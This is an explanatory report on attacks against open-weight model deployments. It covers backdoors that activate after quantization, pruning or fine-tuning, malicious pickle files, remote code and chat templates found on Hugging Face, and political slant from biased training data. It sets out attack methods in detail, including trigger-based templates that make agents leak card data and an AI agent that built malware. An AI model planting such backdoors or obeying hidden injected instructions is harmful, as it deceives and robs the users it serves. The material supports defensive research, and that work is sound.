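Some runtimes quantize a model as they load it, so the file on disk never changes. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a single set of weights that ran as a normal agent at 16 bits and as a malicious one in NF4, a 4-bit format. The backdoor also needed a trigger in the text a tool returned to the agent. With that trigger, the attack on Qwen3.5-9B worked in all 30 trials after quantization and in none of 30 at 16 bits. Comparing file hashes would not distinguish the two agents, since both use the same file.

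An attacker can also leave a trusted model untouched and publish only an adapter for it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who adds an adapter $\Delta W$ to a trusted model $W$, tests $W + \Delta W$, and then runs $Q(W) + \Delta W$, where $Q(W)$ is the quantized model. For one chosen type of input, the team trained adapters to give the right answer with $W$ and the attacker's answer with $Q(W)$.

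One of these adapters was a content filter for Llama-3.1-8B. At full precision, it wrongly passed 7.33% of requests in a prohibited category, the same rate as the clean adapter it came from. After NF4 quantization, it passed 70.67%, while the clean adapter passed 7.67%. Two other adapters, one that classified financial news and one that chose which function a program should call, gave the attacker's answer at least 88% of the time under all five quantization methods the team used in training.

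### Pruning

Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Wanda, one common method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the input it acts on, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Anyone can calculate these scores for a published model, so an attacker can predict fairly well which weights a user will delete.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, trained bad behaviour into the weights that pruning was likely to keep. They then cancelled the behaviour by training a small number of the weights that pruning was likely to delete. When a user prunes the model, the cancelling weights disappear and the bad behaviour returns. In many of the tests, pruning deleted more than 99% of the cancelling weights.

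How well the attack worked depended on the pruning method. The team altered three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to mention McDonald's once pruned. Before pruning, each did so in under 1% of answers. After Wanda removed half the weights, the rate was at least 96.6% in every model. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. After it removed a fifth of the weights, the rate was between 9.1% and 24.9%. Quantizing the models after pruning made little difference.

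### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder for an attacker to predict, because the user chooses the data, the method and the length of training. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, dealt with this by simulating a user. At every step of the attacker's training, the program copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general-purpose instructions, and measures how strongly the copy shows the bad behaviour. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will show more of it. The attacker's loss is

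$$L(\theta) = \lambda_1 L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{bad}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{bad}}(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

The first term keeps the published weights $\theta$ close to normal behaviour, as in the general backdoor objective. The second is small when the fine-tuned copy, $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$, misbehaves. The third does the same for a copy with random noise $\varepsilon$ added to its weights, to stand in for the kinds of fine-tuning the attacker did not simulate. Working out exactly how a change to the original affects the copy would take a lot of computation, so the program applies the correction calculated for the copy to the original.

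As published, an altered Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers. Fine-tuning it on mathematics raised this to 65.3%, on code to 47.2%, and on medical questions to 43.8%. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset left it at 0.6%, probably because those examples train the model to answer ordinary questions normally. A Llama-3.2-3B altered to comply with harmful requests complied with 3.1% of them as published and 89.9% after fine-tuning on code. Part of that rise is unrelated to the attack, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens safeguards. An unaltered model went from 4.4% to 42.7%.

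The paper calls the attack robust to users' choices, but its own tests on Llama-3.2-1B give a more mixed picture. They measured how often the model mentioned McDonald's after different kinds of fine-tuning:

| How the user fine-tuned | Medical data | Code data | Mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
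| With a LoRA adapter | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| One-fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| With SGD, a simpler training algorithm | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Because LoRA is widely used, the attack would have only a weak effect on many users' models. As the paper points out, that could be enough for an attacker who needs only some victims. The attack also made the models somewhat worse. Phi-2's score on ARC, a test of science questions, fell from 76.3% to 66.5%, which might put users off. The team tested only models with up to 3 billion weights, because simulating the user's fine-tuning takes so much computing.

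*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the idea to vision encoders, the models that turn images into numbers for other software to use. The attacker has to guess the victim's task well enough to collect similar data. Quantization suits an attacker better than fine-tuning because most users pick from a short list of formats, and each format rounds in a known way.

In all these experiments, the researchers built the malicious model themselves. None of the papers reports finding one published by someone else. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because hardly anyone seems to have looked. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues noted that hubs such as Hugging Face did not thoroughly test how models behave after quantization.

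### What users can do, and what it costs

Users can test the exact version they will run, after every change they make to it. This works against all the attacks above if the tests provoke the bad behaviour, but repeating them for each format and each fine-tune takes time. The tests must also cover more than the user's own task, since a model fine-tuned on mathematics may do well at mathematics and still advertise hamburgers. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, so users can check early. They also suggest trying to bring out dormant behaviour before a full fine-tune by adding noise to the downloaded model or quantizing it, which takes less compute.

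Li and colleagues propose a more systematic test for adapters. The user asks the model the same questions, with known answers, before and after quantization. For each category of question, the user counts the answers that were right before and wrong after, and rejects the adapter if the count in any category exceeds a set limit. Counting by category matters because a backdoor that affects only one topic may barely change the overall score. But the test would miss a backdoor that also needs a text trigger, like the one in *AGENTQ*, unless the questions happened to contain that trigger.

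Users can also download the original developer's full-precision weights and do the quantization themselves. This protects them from a dishonest converter, who could add a backdoor during quantization, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *LLMQuA*. The full-precision download takes up about four times as much space as a 4-bit version, and quantizing to some formats requires a lot of computing. Quantizing the model themselves does not protect users if the attacker made the full-precision model, or if they then add a malicious adapter.

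Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding them takes almost no computing. It pushes some weights out of the ranges the attacker worked out, so they round to different values. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their altered Phi-2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after quantization from 18.5% to 97.5%, with little effect on benchmarks. At 0.0001, only 32.6% of the code was secure. At 0.01, the model's score on a programming test dropped from about 48% to 14%. The right amount differs between models, and a user who doesn't know what the attack does cannot easily tell whether the noise has stopped it.

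Noise also does little against planted outliers. In eight setups where that attack worked, Seo and colleagues found an average success rate of 68.2% without a defence and 58.7% with noise. With the method from *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which tries to reverse the shift that rounding causes in the weights, the rate was 65.6%. That method worked well against the older attacks, but it lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 5 to 11 points.

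Seo and colleagues' own defence compares the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer on 50 harmless prompts. It feeds both versions the same input, finds the main directions in which their outputs differ, and adds a correction that restores the full-precision output in those directions. A small correction cut the outlier attack's success rate to 6.9%, and a full one cut it to 0.3%. The small correction adds about 3% to the model's memory use. The full one raised average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which loses much of the memory that quantization saved. The team did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and keeps the two versions' outputs similar on harmless prompts.

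## Malicious code and instructions in the files around the weights

An attacker doesn't need to change a model's weights to harm the people who download it. The attacker can put malicious code in the weight file, in Python files that come with the model, or in unused space at the end of a file. They can also use a chat template to add instructions that the user never sees. Researchers have found all four methods in use on public model hubs.

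### Pickle files

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, traditionally saves models in pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving data. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call a function by name. An attacker can name a function that runs a system command. The command then runs when someone loads the file, before the model produces any output.

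*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a repository that was presented as a Qwen2 model but contained no weights. It held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The repository had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. Each of Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet run. Rapid7, a security company, found pickle files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control the computer.

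Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded only plain weights from these files by default and refused to run other functions. Older versions, and programs that turn this protection off, are still exposed.

### Code that comes with the model

When a model comes with its own Python files, its configuration file lists which ones Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, should import. Transformers imports them only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then runs with the user's permissions, before any weights load. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined this practice across several model hubs, including Hugging Face, and consider it a critical security concern.

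Leaving the setting off normally blocks the attack. However, SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even with the setting off. Users who need the custom code can read it first and pin the version they read.

In October 2026, the company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories, uploaded from seven Hugging Face accounts, that relied on this setting. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the repositories posed as small Qwen2 test models and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped,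 and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later one could break out of a container, an isolated environment for running software, and take over the host server.

Pluto discovered the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov published the article on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still online. The hub's scanners had missed the campaign because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the attacker's Python code would do.

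The main repository had been downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October. Pluto warns that this is not a count of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which also suggests there were fewer infections than downloads. Nine machines, apparently from one cluster, started mining together and stopped after about six minutes, possibly because an administrator had noticed.

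ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts a different campaign, which JFrog found on 24 November 2026. A new account had published a supposed fine-tune of Llama 3.2. JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX, built for hacking and running on GPT-5.4, had made, uploaded and tested it. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

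The fake model had three ways to run its code:

- The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`.
- Two pickle files contained the same code. PyTorch's default setting blocks them.
- The chat template tried to escape from the software that processes templates and run code on the computer. Transformers prevents this by processing templates in a sandbox, but some model servers don't.

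The code collected passwords and keys from the server's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers use Hugging Face would probably see nothing odd in that traffic. It can block this route by allowing downloads from the site but not uploads.

Fourteen seconds after publication, the agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, since renamed, published a second model without weights. There was no pickle file to scan, so Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the attacker had received data from a real victim.

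### What safetensors prevents and leaves open

Hugging Face developed the safetensors file format to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor, or block of weights, and the rest is numbers. It contains no steps for the loader to carry out, so it cannot run code the way a pickle file can. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors do not fill it exactly, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. An attacker therefore cannot attach a program to the end.

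The safetensors format protects only the weight file. A repository with safetensors weights can still include malicious Python code, and its chat template is in a separate file that an attacker can edit. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

A valid weights file can contain malware. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where small changes hardly affect the output. Malware stored this way does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

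### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

Chat templates are usually written in the Jinja language. They need conditions and loops because a model may need different text depending on whether it has tools or should reason at length. A GGUF file stores the template with the weights.

A template can run malicious code on the computer if the runtime lets it call Python functions. A 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, allowed this until the maintainers restricted what templates could do. Such restrictions cannot stop a template from adding text to the conversation, because templates are designed to do that.

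*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, a study by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu that first appeared in February 2026, tests templates that add an instruction only when the user's message contains a trigger. If $T$ is the original template and $m$ the conversation, the altered template $T'$ produces

$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi \,\Vert\, T(m) & \text{if the latest user message in } m \text{ contains } t,\\[2pt] T(m) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

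where $t$ is the trigger, $\pi$ is the attacker's instruction, and $\Vert$ means that one text comes directly before the other. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

A template backdoor leaves the model's input unchanged unless the trigger appears, so it does not shift the model's probabilities on ordinary prompts at all, whereas Tanveer's weight edits shifted them slightly. When the trigger appears, the template inserts an instruction above the application's own, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative. A filter that checks the user's messages misses this instruction because the template adds it afterwards.

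The team tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, an ordinary request for precision triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, ranging from 4% for the GPT-OSS family to 25% for Qwen. Neither the trigger alone nor the altered template alone made much difference. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

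In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer. On average, models included a visible link in 90% of triggered answers, a link hidden in the page's code in 81%, and an encoded one in 67%. They never did so without the trigger. The team repeated its tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average, so switching to another runtime would not help a user.

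The same method worked on agents. The researchers ran a web-browsing agent on Qwen3-14B with an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card number, security code and address to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent given a different template added the attacker's script to a web application, and the script stole login details from people who opened it.

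Results on two standard sets of agent tasks were less uniform. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often kept working on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so its lower score does not mean that it detected the attack. On the other set, adding an instruction to ignore injected commands cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

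The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and later removed them. They published the scan results for one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, which passed without a warning. The hub checked for known malware, unsafe pickle files and dangerous binary code, but a text template with an extra condition is none of these. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had promised a fix when the paper came out.

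Templates are much easier to inspect than weights because they are readable text. A user can compare a downloaded template with the original developer's, or have the runtime use a reviewed copy instead of the one in the file. Many honest uploaders customise their templates, so a difference alone is weak evidence of tampering. The researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates across roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. A hub could plausibly review that many, at least with automated help, but an attacker can disguise the added lines to get past a simple scanner.

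### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the models, both with a Windows trojan after the last tensor. A GGUF file's header gives the position of every tensor, and runtimes read only those parts of the file, so the extra bytes neither run nor affect the model's answers. In one model, the attacker put about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan to fool scanners that check only the end of a file. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan so it no longer looked like a program.

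The trojan could not extract or start itself, so Mir2k used the chat template for this. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), both models had clean templates when they were uploaded on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. A user who ran that command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

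Someone who inspected the template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that copies from those first days contain the trojan but not the instruction that activates it. Users who pinned the earlier version would therefore not have received the instruction unless they updated to the latest one.

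The trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets. To start it, the user had to load the model and then run an unexplained command that appeared at the top of every answer, which would presumably have made many people suspicious.

The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and promoted them to people working in security. The weight files contained no trojan. When a user's message included a very common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work without any action by the user if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to use PowerShell. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it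 did.

Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files in Malspark's tests. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up more than 2 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

Malspark has released a free tool that checks templates and the ends of files without running anything. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without the extra bytes at the end, leaving the weights unchanged. GGUF runtimes could refuse files that end with unexplained bytes, as the safetensors loader does.

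Hugging Face disabled all five repositories after the report. Faisal put the total at 2,807 downloads on 28 November, though some of the later ones may have come from people investigating the attack. Cornelißen found all five still disabled the next day. However, a copy of one timdedid model was still available in Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads, and its hash matched that of the malicious file.

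### Look-alike and reused names

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected to come out soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone can put a famous model's name in a repository title, and the account name in front of it may be the only sign that the model's developer had nothing to do with the repository.

A more successful imitation appeared in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports on a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with an almost identical description. The repository included a script that downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows. It was among the hub's top trending repositories, and its counter showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That is about 80 times the total for the five Malspark models, although this attack was technically much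 simpler. Its popularity probably made it look more trustworthy to later visitors.

Programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name, but even the correct names can lead to an attacker's model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that if the original owner deletes or transfers a model, an attacker may be able to register the abandoned account name and upload a different model at the old address. Any company software that still uses that address would then fetch the attacker's model. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still considers it a threat to any organisation that selects models by name alone.

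Following a link from the developer's website helps users avoid imitations, and pinning a version and its hash helps protect them if the files are later replaced. But users cannot tell from a hash whether the first copy was safe, and they need a signature from the developer to confirm who made it.

### How common these attacks are

Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 650,000. Only 226,310 of those repositories contain GGUF files, so a fairer rate is about one in 45,000. Either way, a person who picks a well-known model from its developer's account is very unlikely to encounter one of these attacks.

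The other reports add few cases, and their counts are easy to misread. Of the 13 repositories in the JFrog case, only two posed as usable models, while nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier group of suspicious uploads, about a fifth of which could open a reverse shell. Many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so they may have been security researchers' experiments rather than attacks.

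Download counts are an even weaker guide to harm. Malspark refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title of its report but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

Most of the confirmed attacks used ordinary malware, such as miners, password stealers and trojans, with a model's name to lure victims. Two of the most popular fakes worked through a script, and neither needed to contain a working model. Familiar precautions therefore prevent much of the damage: not running strangers' code, keeping passwords off the machine that loads the model, and denying agents command-line access unless they need it.

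Malspark's low count comes from a scan that looked only for suspicious templates and hidden bytes in files that were online on one day. Hugging Face had disabled the JFrog repositories two days earlier, and the scan could have missed a well-disguised template. It did not test what any model had learned, so it provides no estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights.

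## Fine-tuning on biased data

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own sales emails will probably end up with an assistant that recommends the company's products. Because this kind of bias can arise by accident and affect every answer on the subject, users are more likely to encounter it than a backdoor, which activates only when its trigger appears. They may not recognise it, though, because even a fair model sometimes favours one side. The bias shows only in the pattern across many answers, and most users see just a few.

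### Where a slant comes from

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company wanted to show how easily someone could plant a falsehood in an open model. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI's. PoisonGPT's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. This is evidence that a benchmark can miss a planted falsehood, but not that training data can shift a model's opinions, because Mithril used a method that edits single facts.

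Developers may also slant a model to comply with the law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and the regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

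Models can also favour particular companies. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. The estimates were lower when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude is a hosted model, and the experiment did not establish what in its training caused this. Users of any model would struggle to notice such a bias because each estimate looks reasonable by itself.

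The last cause is carelessness about data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of state media articles, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. Someone who collected Uyghur web pages to adapt a model to the language would be training it partly on government messaging. A few developers guard against this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a European model's training data, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics and so leaves mostly the official view online.

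A model's answers rarely show which of these causes is responsible. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the choice of training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules all at once.

### How fine-tuning shifts a model's answers

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question $x$ with an answer $y$ for the model to imitate. Training reduces the loss

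$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the data does. If 70% of the example answers to a contested question favour one party, training moves the model towards favouring that party 70% of the time. Every example can be accurate. A set of true news stories about one party's scandals will still produce a slant if it leaves out the other party's.

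In preference fine-tuning, people or another model compare two answers and pick the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $p_0$ is the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how close the model must stay to $p_0$.

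This loss can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and raters choose A 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when the odds of A over B are $(0.55/0.45)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that is about 7.4 to 1, so the model would choose A about 88% of the time. Training usually stops before it gets that far, but raters with a slight bias could still produce a model with a much stronger one, even if nobody tried to influence it.

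### How much data it takes

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment on political slant. They chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media, then trained it further on news items that the Chinese state had scripted. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that after 6,400 items, the model's answer was friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, but after training on 64,000 items the model described China as democratic.

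One person could assemble a dataset of 6,400 news items, and computing power is not much of an obstacle either, since JFrog's researchers trained their backdoored adapter on one computer. Commercial slant also seems easy to produce, judging by the models that researchers trained to mention McDonald's.

Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss these changes. Most of their questions have one correct answer, and few concern the slanted subject. If 10 questions out of 10,000 touch on it and the model gets all 10 wrong, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points. A slanted answer may also contain no factual errors, so a benchmark would not mark it wrong. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary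 evaluations may not detect.

### Measuring a slant

Someone who suspects a slant can put the same contested questions to two models and count how often each favours one side. The number of answers they need from each model is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' true rates of slanted answers. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a rate of 55% from one of 50%, the calculation is $7.84 \times 0.4975 / 0.0025$, or about 1,560 answers per model. A rate of 60% would take only about 385 answers, but a rate of 51% would take about 39,000.

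The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but five answers to the same question are usually similar, so they provide less information than answers to five different questions. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the tester needs $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ times as many answers, or about 4,700 for the 55% case. An individual user who tries 20 questions could notice only a very large slant.

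A model's measured slant also depends on the wording and setting of the questions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions. Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger in Chinese models. Chinese models generally leaned less towards China when told that a company in the United States was using them, and apparently also when run as coding agents. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, some results changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about which answer was expected of them. A single score for a model's slant is therefore of little use to someone unless the test resembles the way they will use the model.

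Testers also have to decide what counts as neutral. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Another tester could reasonably use a different definition and get a different score from the same answers. Comparing two models, or one model before and after fine-tuning, partly avoids this problem because the same definition applies to both.

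### Slant in Chinese open-weight models

The US government has measured slant in several Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST, its standards agency, published an evaluation of DeepSeek by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had a policy to promote, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

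In CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese it scored about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The scores are not comparable with those from CAISI's September evaluation because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

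Three later CAISI evaluations of leading Chinese models give no score for political slant, so a company choosing among these models has to look elsewhere for one. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and cost in the spring. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities, safeguards and resistance to attacks on agents. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking ability.

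To test why Chinese models differ, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

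All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese training data does not explain the whole difference. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, whereas weaker technology should have made the Chinese models do about as badly on those too. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four Chinese models, but it also came from a university, which might explain the same result. Pan and Xu think that government rules are probably an important cause, but caution that an observational study cannot prove it. Seven of their nine models also date from 2023.

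Counting refusals would now miss much of the slant in Chinese models. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still often refuses political questions, but that other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. They do not always follow the official line, however. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the main areas. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports on a test of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), Airbnb and Uber use Alibaba's Qwen, which does not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests.

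A slant can also turn up in routine work, which matters because most businesses don't ask their software about Hong Kong. In some of Ozerov's tasks, models including OpenAI's newest image model inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A translator or report writer who missed the wording would pass it on to readers.

Models from other countries also have slants. Meta's Oversight Board, whose report Osmonbekov summarises, asked ten commercial models for material criticising political leaders. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and wrote all five criticising Donald Trump. The board ran its tests from Australia, where Chinese law does not apply. National loyalty doesn't fully explain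 DeepSeek's answers either, since *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly.

### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that political terms in a prompt changed the quality of the code a model wrote. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions. Some versions added irrelevant details about the customer, such as that it was a bank, was based in Tibet or was run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 prompts to DeepSeek-R1 five times, for 30,250 answers. It ran the published weights on its own machines, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results.

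When the instructions included no added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

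In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website, the result also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

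The figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, but by the sample-size formula, reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410. With 121 versions, a few differences of that size would appear by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several of the effects were statistically significant but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. A language model graded the code and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, but the political terms might have influenced its grades if it could see them. The overall result is more convincing because the effect was strongest for the topics that Beijing considers sensitive, which chance would not explain.

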